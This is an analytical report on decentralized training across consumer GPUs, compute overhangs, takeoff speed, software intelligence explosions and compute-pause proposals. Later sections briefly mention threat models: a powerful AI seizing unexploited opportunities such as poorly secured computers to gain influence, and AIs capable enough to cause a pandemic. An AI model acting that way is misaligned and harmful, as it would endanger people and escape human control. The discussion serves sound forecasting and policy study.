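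The downloads are much larger, but according to Epoch AI, the machines can keep generating with a version of the model two to five updates old while the new one arrives.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used this method to improve QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Anyone could contribute a machine to generate attempts, and trusted central machines checked the work and updated the parameters. The generating machines used about four times as much computation as the central ones. Jaghouar and colleagues say consumer GPUs can generate the attempts, but the model takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which requires two RTX 5090s or three RTX 4090s.

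Volunteers could therefore do most of the computing needed to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. But someone has to train the ordinary model first, and the updates still came from a central cluster. Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, entirely in a central cluster.

### How much efficiency is lost as machines are added

When copies of a model train separately, each learns from only part of the data between exchanges, so the shared model learns less from the same amount of computation. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measures how much higher a model's loss (its error in predicting text) is with DiLoCo than with ordinary training on the same amount of text.

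The results also allow an estimate of the extra compute needed to make up for the higher loss. In ordinary training, they found that loss falls in proportion to N^(−0.0953), where N is the number of parameters. They increased the training text in proportion to N, so compute grows as N². This gives:

compute needed = (loss with DiLoCo ÷ ordinary loss)^(2 ÷ 0.0953)

| Parameters | Extra loss with 4 copies | Extra loss with 8 copies | Compute needed with 8 copies, relative to ordinary training |
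|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 2.0% | 3.9% | 2.2-fold |
| 335 million | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.5-fold |
| 1.3 billion | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.3-fold |
| 2.4 billion | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.25-fold |

DiLoCo's extra loss compared with ordinary training shrinks as models grow, and with two copies of the model it did slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters and above. But the gap may not keep shrinking. With four copies, DiLoCo's loss was still 0.29 percent higher at 10 billion parameters, about the same gap as at 2.4 billion.

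Epoch AI reads the results as a 1.5-fold compute penalty for 8 copies and extrapolates to a sixfold penalty for 10,000. A formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to model size and number of copies gives a nearly ninefold penalty for 10,000. Neither extrapolation is reliable, because the experiments used at most 8 copies.

Splitting the model across machines reduces this problem, because a hundred machines then hold far fewer than a hundred copies. Pluralis had about a hundred machines and at most 16 or so copies of any group of layers. It still chose not to add more machines to the slowest group, because it expected slower learning to outweigh the extra processing speed.

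Low bandwidth also leaves chips idle. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, training a DeepSeek-V3-sized model with 300 local steps between synchronizations requires 1.7 gigabits a second to keep the chips busy half the time. That is 28 times a typical home upload speed, so DiLoCo also needs heavy compression to work over home connections.

### What developers have trained so far

Prime Intellect first tested DiLoCo across continents in 2024. Its paper *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) describes how four sites in three countries, each with eight H100s, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model over links of 127 to 935 megabits a second. The sites worked alone for about 67 minutes and then spent five minutes exchanging updates.

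INTELLECT-1 was trained later that year on up to 112 H100s across three continents, connected at 0.5 to 4 gigabits a second. The servers trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for one to seven minutes. They spent 83 percent of the time computing when the run spanned continents and 96 percent when all of them were in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came out around the same time and took a similar amount of compute, so training over the internet doesn't seem to have made it much less capable.

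The largest run so far seems to be Covenant-72B, from March 2026, which used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone could join and earn rewards through a cryptocurrency network called Bittensor, but each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-center chips. On average, 17 participants contributed at a time, with about 135 chips in total. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text.

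A large model can still perform poorly. In the same comparison, Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research trained over the internet, scored 24.2 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing on a test with four choices per question.

Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B's participants took only 70 seconds to exchange updates after every 20 minutes of training, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second and uploads to 110. But their compression settings make each update about 2 gigabytes, so downloading updates from 19 other participants at that download speed would take ten minutes. The reported time makes more sense if the limit applied to each GPU rather than to each eight-GPU server. The amount each participant must download also grows with the number of participants, so this method would not work for thousands of homes.

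Google's test also used equipment very different from a home network. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using its own TPU chips and links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In related tests, Google's Gemma 4 models averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks when trained with this method and 64.4 percent with ordinary training. In a simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training, but 0.84 is still 14 times a typical home upload speed. Large companies can use these methods to join their own data centers, so better networking software doesn't specifically favor consumer GPUs.

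The run that came closest to using gaming PCs was Pluralis-8B, which ended in June 2026. Over 40 days, it used 3.08 × 10²² FLOP to train on 500 billion tokens. In all, 330 outside machines took part, with about 60 connected at any time. They joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The system trained 63 percent as fast as an H100 cluster with the same computing power.

Avraham and colleagues describe the outside machines as predominantly consumer GPUs, but that category includes workstation cards such as the RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 gigabytes of memory. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 gaming cards made up 55 percent of all outside machines that took part, but only 40 to 50 percent of those connected at a given time. Pluralis also ran 44 machines of its own in data centers. By Nvidia's specifications, the gaming cards supplied only about an eighth of the total peak computing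 power, and Pluralis's machines supplied more than half.

| Run | Published | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Data-center chips (up to 112 H100s) |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ | Data-center chips (about 135 B200s) |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | April 2026 | 12 billion | – | Data-center chips (Google TPUs) |
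| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10²² | 25 to 30 gaming cards at a time, with workstation and data-center cards |

Most gaming PCs could not have joined, because Pluralis required 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory and a download speed of 200 megabits a second. Half of the outside machines had more than 500 gigabytes of main memory, which suggests that many of the gaming cards were in servers rather than in homes.

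Bandwidth above the required speed made no difference to how much work a machine did. Machines with longer network delays did less work, partly because they also tended to have slower GPUs.

The model's loss stayed close to that of a reference model trained in one cluster. But the reference used the same compressed layers, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines and slow links did little harm, not how much the compression affected the loss.

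### How much computing power volunteers could gather

Finding enough chips is a harder problem for larger runs than bandwidth, which Epoch AI doesn't expect to be the main limit. Epoch estimates that stronger compression would have let INTELLECT-1's network train a model 8 times larger, and that overlapping communication with training would have doubled the size again. Training compute grows with the square of model size if the amount of text grows in proportion, so a model 16 times larger would take about 256 times as much compute, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

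The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move. Epoch AI puts its peak speed at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A network that ran at that speed for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 and a twenty-fifth of the amount used to train Grok 4.

That comparison is optimistic. Long gives the peak as 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which would halve the total, and notes that it was temporary. It came in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people wanted to help. Folding@home's volunteers also work on separate pieces of the problem, so their machines don't lose time exchanging updates.

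An estimate based on the stock of gaming cards is similar. If one owner in a hundred lent a card for eight hours a day, the cards would have a combined peak of 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The outside machines in the Pluralis run worked in groups that achieved about 20 percent of peak. At that rate, 100 days of training would yield about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's total. This estimate ignores the penalty for having many copies and the fact that most of the cards have too little memory. It also requires 2 million volunteers, whereas Pluralis received requests from 612 internet addresses.

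Paying people for their computing power could attract far more hardware, as it has for Bitcoin, whose "miners" earn money by running computers that secure the currency. Long points out that Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about a hundred times the power of the largest AI clusters of the time. Epoch AI instead compares the money invested. The network is worth roughly $30 billion (about 943 units of mining capacity at $30 million each), which would pay for an AI data center of only about one gigawatt, able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

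Comparing by cost is more useful, because AI chips cost much more per watt than mining machines. Mining machines can't train AI, so investors would have to buy new hardware, and someone would have to pay them to run it. Bitcoin rewards miners with new coins, while an AI network needs a model that earns money or a token that people want to hold. Paid participants also have good reason to choose the most efficient chips, as Covenant-72B's participants did, so a paid network would probably look more like a group of small data centers than a crowd of gamers.

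Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown 5-fold a year. At the end of 2025, frontier runs were still about 1,000 times larger. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that decentralized networks could attract enough hardware to sustain their growth for that long, and concludes that they will not reach the frontier this decade.

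Progress in 2026 supports that conclusion. Consilience used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025, so 20-fold growth would have meant a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that.

### If training takes only one lifetime of computation

The difficulty so far comes from how much computation today's methods need. Training INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is far too little for a leading language model but equals the brain-based estimate for training a human-level AI. If someone found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as the brain, a network like the one Prime Intellect assembled in 2024 would have enough arithmetic capacity to train a human-level AI.

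About 530 RTX 4090 gaming cards could also supply that much computation in 40 days. Each card, running at 20 percent of its 16-bit peak, would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time. Pluralis has run a network a fifth that size, though its machines were faster on average.

Whether the network would be fast enough depends on how the new algorithm learns. To fit 20 years of experience into 40 days, a single mind would have to run about 180 times faster than a person's, so a thought that takes a person 0.3 seconds would have to take less than 2 milliseconds. The median network delay in the Pluralis run was 28 milliseconds, which is too long for such a mind to run across GPUs in different homes.

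Hundreds of copies could instead learn separately and periodically exchange updates, as in DiLoCo. At 60 megabits a second, uploading the 10 gigabytes that Byrnes first estimated for the cortex would take 22 minutes, and uploading the 100 gigabytes he later estimated would take 3.7 hours. Either would be manageable once every day or two, even without compression. But if a mind needs one byte per synapse, or 100 terabytes, a single upload would take five months, which would make the scheme unworkable.

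The copies must also be able to merge. Averaging works for language models because the copies start from the same parameters and don't move far apart between exchanges. Copies of a brain-like algorithm might develop differently, and averaging two of them could ruin both. This can't be tested until someone has the algorithm.

Even if training across many consumer GPUs worked, renting data-center chips would be easier. At 40 percent of peak speed, a training run of 6 × 10²² FLOP would take about 42,000 H100-hours, or four weeks on 64 H100s. At the price Karpathy paid for nanochat, about $3 per H100-hour, that would cost roughly $130,000, less than 100 RTX 5090s cost at launch. The chips would also be in one building with fast links between them. A cluster of 64 chips is small enough that rules based on cluster size might not cover it.

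## How fast capability would rise after the discovery

A new learning algorithm usually starts as a small result, such as a toy model that learns something other methods can't. Its developers then have to tune it, write efficient code for it and train a full-sized system. After that they can copy the system onto other machines and put the copies to work, including on AI research. How sudden the jump looks depends on how long these steps take and how many are finished before outsiders notice.

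### From a first result to a trained AI

Tuning means finding the settings and small changes that make an algorithm work at full size. Nobody can predict how long it will take, because that depends on what the developers don't yet understand. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes notes that large language models went from nonexistent in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, but thinks a new paradigm could move faster because the huge data centers and large pool of experts that developers had to build up for language models already exist.

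More chips shorten this step because developers can try many versions at once. If one full training run takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, the brain-based estimate, a site with a million H100-equivalents could complete about 8,000 runs in parallel in two weeks, while a group with 64 rented H100s could do only one run at a time.

Efficient code can matter as much as tuning, since a careless first version may run 20 times slower than the hardware allows. Writing that code may take years. FlashAttention, which does the same mathematics as standard attention with less memory traffic, appeared five years after the Transformer. AI agents might now do such work much faster, because they are good at improving a score and speed is easy to score, but nobody has measured how long they would need with an unfamiliar algorithm.

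Byrnes's two main posts place this work at different times. The 75 percent figure for a single RTX 4090 allows about three years for it after the discovery. *Foom & Doom 1* assumes that developers do most of it early, while the method still looks unimportant, because nobody would wait a year for a training run if a few months of programming could shorten it. That is plausible for a group that believes in its method, but most of the engineering that made Transformers fast came after they were famous and many people had a reason to work on them.

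Byrnes expects the training run to take a couple of weeks on something like ten H100s, but the FLOP estimates imply a longer run or more GPUs. Byrnes guesses that training would take 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is eight times the figure based on PaLM. Ten H100s at 40 percent of peak speed would need two months for that, and nearly six months for 6 × 10²² FLOP. Finishing in two weeks would take about 40 H100s for 2 × 10²² FLOP and 125 for 6 × 10²². Renting them would cost roughly $40,000 to $130,000, which a startup or a university group could afford.

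A giant cluster would not shorten the training run in proportion to its size. A 300,000-chip site could do the arithmetic in eight minutes, but the AI would have to learn some things before others, and nobody knows how much of the learning developers could run in parallel.

Copying the AI takes little time if its parameters fit in a small file. Byrnes later estimated that the cortex stores 100 gigabytes. A file that size takes 80 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit line and about an hour over a 200-megabit home connection. If the AI needs one byte per synapse, the file is 100 terabytes, and the same transfers take 22 hours and 46 days respectively.

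Finding available chips may take longer than sending the file. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 percent that year. A company that owns chips can reassign them as soon as it is willing to interrupt their current work, but everyone else would have to outbid existing customers.

### How many copies could run

One H100-equivalent provides about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so it can run ten copies of an AI that needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The table applies this calculation to four sets of hardware. The figure for Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, is Epoch AI's projection for July 2026. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since 2024.

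| Hardware | Copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each | At 10¹⁵ | At 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 rented H100s | 640 | 64 | None |
| Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) | 3 million | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Colossus 2 (1.1 million) | 11 million | 1.1 million | 11,000 |
| All AI chips running at the end of 2025 (about 16 million) | 160 million | 16 million | 160,000 |

These are peak speeds, but a copy can work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person. Three million copies running at 40 percent of peak speed would therefore do the work of roughly five million full-time staff. The owner could also run fewer copies at higher speed, if the code allowed it.

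Memory limits could greatly reduce the number of copies that could run. Copies of today's language models share one set of parameters, but Byrnes expects brain-like AIs to keep learning after training, so the copies would gradually diverge. If each copy needed its own 100 gigabytes, 300,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each could hold only 240,000 copies. If each copy needed 100 terabytes, the same GPUs could hold only 240. Storing only what each copy had learned since it was made would save memory, but a new algorithm might not allow that.

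Running many copies also doesn't guarantee much useful work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers the possibility that the first AI able to do research needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people.

### Byrnes's case for a jump within two years

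Byrnes expects a sharp takeoff even if no AI ever helps to improve AI. The takeoff starts when the new kind of AI first does something that makes many people see it as a path to human-level AI, such as useful research that language models can't do. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that it will then take 0 to 2 calendar years, and 0 to 30 person-years of research, to reach superintelligence, defined as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By Byrnes's account, the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which language models automate AI research.

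The difference arises mainly because a brain-like AI would not get its first abilities by imitating people, as language models do. Byrnes argues that any obstacle that would keep it from reaching superintelligence would also keep it from using language or doing serious intellectual work. By the time it impressed anyone, its developers would have removed nearly all of those obstacles. They could then add more artificial neurons, run it faster, or make copies and merge what the copies learned.

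At the lower end of the range, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps within a week. The resulting system would still have gaps in its knowledge. To answer a question about cryptocurrency, for example, it might have to spend a day reading and trying out code, but it would work fast enough to fit months or years of human study into that day.

Byrnes also expects no product to appear beforehand. If training is cheap, the developers don't need revenue to pay for chips, and their engineers would achieve more by improving the AI than by preparing a product. Outsiders would then have no sales, customers or large construction projects to warn them.

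The estimate is mainly a prediction about how little warning the world would get, rather than about total development time. Byrnes would still count the takeoff as sharp if years of tuning came before the starting point. The prediction depends on the developers having nothing impressive to show until they are almost finished.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, expects developers to have a weaker version of the new method first and to combine it with language models, so that its effects blend into existing trends. Greenblatt also predicts that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

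Greenblatt argued that a simple core doesn't imply quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the essentials of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to get this far, and the brain looks more complicated. Byrnes replied that people tend to overstate the brain's complexity. Greenblatt answered that even the parts that matter for intelligence are probably far more complex than a language model, and that leaving out some of those parts would badly hurt performance.

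Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagreed about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers could train a brain-like AI on the best human data, using something like 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make it useful earlier and its capability rise more gradually. Byrnes thinks imitating people would interfere with the AI's learning. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she can learn by asking what he means, and a reflex to repeat his words instead would get in the way. Predicting what Bob will say does help her learn, but Byrnes considers that a different process from imitation. Greenblatt replied that it doesn't matter what the process is called, because human data makes progress through the human range more gradual either way.

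Evidence from the board game Go partly supports each of them. Greenblatt cites a run of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40, with less than a threefold increase in computation, it went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best. This looks like the jump Byrnes describes. But Greenblatt warns that a single run can exaggerate the speed of progress. The final version used a larger network and needed more computation to cover the same range, and Go programs as a group took many years to cover it.

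Byrnes compared language models to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that, contrary to the post's account, this comparison suggests that language models would first automate a large part of human work, and that a new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using enormous computing resources.

Greenblatt's estimates make it possible to work out how much the size of the first successful run matters. In AlphaZero's case, each tenfold increase in compute raised the playing level by perhaps two to four standard deviations of human skill. For AIs that match top human experts, Greenblatt expects only about 1.2. A strongly superhuman AI would be perhaps three standard deviations above the best person, which gives:

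extra compute = 10^(3 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 300-fold

If the first AI to match the best people takes 6 × 10²² FLOP to train, one that is strongly superhuman takes about 2 × 10²⁵. A 300,000-chip site running at 40 percent of peak could train it in two days. But Greenblatt expects the first version to be much less efficient, and gives the example of one that needs 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime. The superhuman version would then take about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or nearly five years on the same site. Its developers would need more chips or better algorithms, and getting either would take time.

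Greenblatt and Byrnes therefore disagree about speed largely because they disagree about how inefficient the first working version would be. Greenblatt thinks the slow step Byrnes couldn't identify is getting from a thousandth of the brain's efficiency to matching it. The history of language models favors Greenblatt, since their developers used far more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime and improved efficiency gradually. Byrnes later studied that history and concluded that it doesn't apply to the new algorithm, because most of the improvements came from language models' dependence on large amounts of data and compute.

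Another commenter suggested that the brain might use 20 separate innovations. Because evolution works by small steps, the commenter argued, each one should have been useful by itself, and an AI with only some of them might be expensive or only as able as an unskilled worker. A different commenter disagreed, saying that engineers developed the steam engine gradually, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answered that an AI lacking essential parts would also fail to impress anyone, so the missing parts would delay the start of the takeoff rather than lengthen it.

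### If weaker versions come first

Paul Christiano expects weaker versions to come first. He therefore predicts, as Byrnes quotes him, that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. On this view, slightly less advanced AI will already have changed the world when advanced AI arrives. Christiano adds that weaker but well-behaved AIs would already be using up the "free energy", the unexploited opportunities (such as poorly secured computers) that a more powerful AI could use to gain influence.

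Byrnes doubts that a more gradual rise would help much. Suppose mediocre AIs spread around the world for a couple of years, followed by a couple of years of AIs at the level of human geniuses, and then superintelligence. Byrnes thinks at least one of those steps would still open up enough new opportunities to overwhelm everything that came before, and that having five steps instead of three would make no difference.

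That conclusion depends on how far ahead the leader is. If several companies reach each stage within weeks of each other, a large step still changes the world quickly, but the first company to take it may not get to exploit it alone. If one group keeps its method secret, Byrnes's version becomes more likely.

### Who gains first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two consequences of cheaper AI. More people can afford any given level of performance, which they call the access effect. Anyone with a fixed budget also gets better performance than before, which they call the performance effect. In their model, performance depends on investment *i* through two functions:

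performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts money into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. A better algorithm raises f_a for everyone. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but anyone with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a much better one.

The same reasoning applies to gaming cards. A 300,000-chip site has about 1.8 million times the 16-bit speed of one RTX 4090, and an algorithm that is 1,000 times better doesn't change that ratio. The five largest owners of AI compute also increased their combined share from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

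With steady progress, large companies would also be first to reach each new ability. At a tenfold algorithmic gain each year, others would need about six years to make up a 1.8-million-fold difference in computing power. A sudden discovery could remove that delay. If it reduced the computing power needed to train a human-level AI to what one card can supply, hobbyists and large companies would pass that level at almost the same time, though the companies could then go much further.

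Pilz and colleagues write that the leaders' advantage shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so better ones add little. They write that the advantage grows when the leaders keep their methods secret, as they increasingly do, or when small differences in performance decide who wins, as in financial trading.

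Their basic model also assumes that everyone gets a new algorithm at once, whereas the discoverer would have it first. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that the discoverer could well be a startup or a university group, because researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones. Such a group might push its method to human level on the machines it has, without first making it attractive to investors. It would keep its lead only while the method stayed secret, since by Byrnes's estimate tens of thousands of groups could afford to train the same AI.

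Byrnes's stronger objection is that an AI can be dangerous even if it is behind the leaders. Causing a pandemic takes a certain absolute level of ability, and Byrnes thinks one or a few AIs as good at science as John von Neumann could probably do it, even if larger AIs exist elsewhere. Large companies and governments might not use their better AIs to protect everyone else. Byrnes compares this to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous and which many intelligent people and powerful institutions haven't stopped.

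Pilz and colleagues partly agree. They think large companies could use better models to find software vulnerabilities before attackers do, but that in biology attackers may have such a large advantage that better models offer little protection. They also note that some dangerous abilities may never require much computation. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which an RTX 4090 could do in about two and a half weeks if memory didn't slow it down. The performance effect is therefore a much better guide to who will have the most capable AI than to who could do serious harm.

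### When the copies do AI research

Putting the copies to work on AI research could speed up progress again. Eth and Davidson use the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed set of chips because AIs keep improving their own software. Better software gives the AIs more research capacity, but each further improvement is harder to find, so whether an explosion happens depends on which effect is stronger.

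Their toy model begins with one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the third takes a little over a month, and the number of AIs in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

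Eth and Davidson measure this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software also doubles the research workforce, so:

time for a doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Eth and Davidson suggest it would take a month or two, down from about six months when they wrote.

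| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 3 doublings, or 8-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 5 doublings, or 32-fold |
| 1 | The same | 12 doublings, or about 4,000-fold |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | No limit in the formula after about 100 days |

Nothing real grows without limit, so the last row means only that progress accelerates until something else stops it. In the 0.7 row, software still improves 32-fold within a year even though progress is slowing down.

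Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought reports Epoch AI's estimates as 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for SAT solvers. Eth and Davidson raise the estimate for AI to between 1 and 4 because these estimates leave out new abilities and improvements made after training.

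### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

All of those estimates come from periods when computers were getting faster. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, so with a fixed number of chips, the extra AI workers might spend their time waiting for results. Some past improvements also worked only at scales that earlier researchers couldn't reach. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves open whether progress would accelerate. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the chance of acceleration at roughly even.

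Eth and Davidson give several reasons the shortage might not matter much. With better algorithms, each experiment would need less compute, so the same chips could run more of them. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also rely on small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

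Small tests help only if their results hold for large models, and Josephson, writing for Epoch AI, calls this a key crux in the debate. Scale-dependent improvements don't show their full value in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues' revised results imply a gain by 2023 of roughly 110-fold (6.8 doublings) at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 3,360-fold (11.7 doublings) for a typical notable model. If an *r* of 1.4 shrank in the same proportion as the doublings, it would fall to 0.8, below the level needed for acceleration. This is only an illustration, because companies would be holding their hardware constant at a far larger scale than 10¹⁸ FLOP.

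Barnett's survey of past innovations offers mixed evidence, because many of them needed only a few chips but the computation needed for a typical one has been growing. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace is also weak evidence about progress on fixed hardware, because leading companies' computing power has been growing quickly. OpenAI's, for example, quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

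The shortage would matter less if the new algorithm needed as little computation as Byrnes expects. A company that can run 8,000 complete trainings in two weeks can test ideas at full scale instead of extrapolating from small tests. Since an algorithm that creates a large overhang also reduces the computation each experiment needs, the objection applies more strongly to language models than to a new paradigm. But if the first version is as wasteful as Greenblatt expects, experiments will need a lot of computation and the objection will still mostly hold.

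Training time could also slow progress, because a better AI can't help until its developers have trained it. Eth and Davidson expect developers to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could make the run three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. If training a human-level AI took two weeks, developers could train 26 generations a year without shortening the runs.

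There may also be less left to gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people, and they count this gap as room for improvement. An algorithm that matched the brain's efficiency would have closed this gap, so further acceleration would require surpassing the brain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives reasons to think this is possible. For instance, if the scaling rules for AI also apply to brains, a human brain would learn best from roughly 10,000 times more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

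MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a software explosion to bring the fastest progress in fields that depend mainly on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. Even if a superintelligent AI could improve its own code in days, it could still have to wait months for clinical trial results.

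## What the scenario means for pauses and limits on computing power

If a new algorithm could put millions of capable AIs onto existing chips within weeks, the algorithm would be safer if it arrived while there were few chips. Some people therefore conclude that slowing AI research is dangerous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that reaching advanced AI sooner would mean "less of a compute overhang" and so probably a slower takeoff.

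Byrnes rejects this argument but explains it in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. The reasoning is that better chips reach more owners every year, so the later the algorithm arrives, the more people can use it at once and the harder it is for governments to agree on rules. Forethought adds that an algorithm may have a larger effect if someone finds it later. A scale-dependent improvement that gives a threefold gain today might give a 100-fold gain once training runs are much bigger.

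### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on chips continuing to accumulate whether or not AI improves. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 120. But companies buy these chips because AI keeps getting better, so faster progress brings more chips. A pause that lowered investors' expectations would slow purchases, although people would still need chips to run existing models.

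Gaming hardware grows much more slowly. The RTX 5090 came out a little over two years after the RTX 4090, but it does only 27 percent more arithmetic and has a third more memory. Jon Peddie's firm expects about as many cards to be in use at the end of 2030 as seem to be in use now. A five-year delay would therefore make little difference to what people could run at home.

The argument also assumes that algorithms don't improve while chips accumulate, which depends on what the pause covers. If governments ban only large training runs, algorithm research continues. At a threefold gain each year, five years of research would multiply effective compute by 243. With 120 times as many chips as well, the first training run after the pause could have about 29,000 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. If governments also stop algorithm research, the factor is 120. If they stop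 the growth in chips too, there is no jump. Any jump would require the pause to end suddenly.

Finally, the argument depends on the overhang still being small, and Byrnes replies that it is far too late to prevent a large one. The table shows how much five more years of chip growth would add, using the same peak speeds as before and ignoring memory.

| One AI needs | Copies on today's data-center chips | Copies after five more years |
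|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 420 million | 50 billion |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 42 million | 5 billion |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 420,000 | 50 million |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 42 | 5,000 |

If Byrnes is right about the first row, the world already has enough hardware to run more AIs than the United States has workers. Delay would make an already huge jump bigger, but moving faster would not prevent it. Delay matters more in the lower rows, where the extra hardware built in the meantime could support a large workforce of AIs instead of a small number. But an AI that needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s or more can't run on a gaming card, so the case against delay is weakest in the scenario where consumer GPUs matter most.

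Byrnes would rather have advanced AI later, because researchers still have a lot to learn about making it safe and need to do that work well in advance.

Supporters of a pause also worry about chips piling up, but they conclude that governments should act sooner. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that the longer governments wait, the further AI hardware will spread and the harder it will be to track. They also think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

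### MIRI's proposed agreement

Scher and his co-authors work at MIRI. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that would enforce these rules:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training runs below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Groups of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
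| Research that advances toward superintelligence | Banned |

The cap is lower than the training compute of some models already public. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

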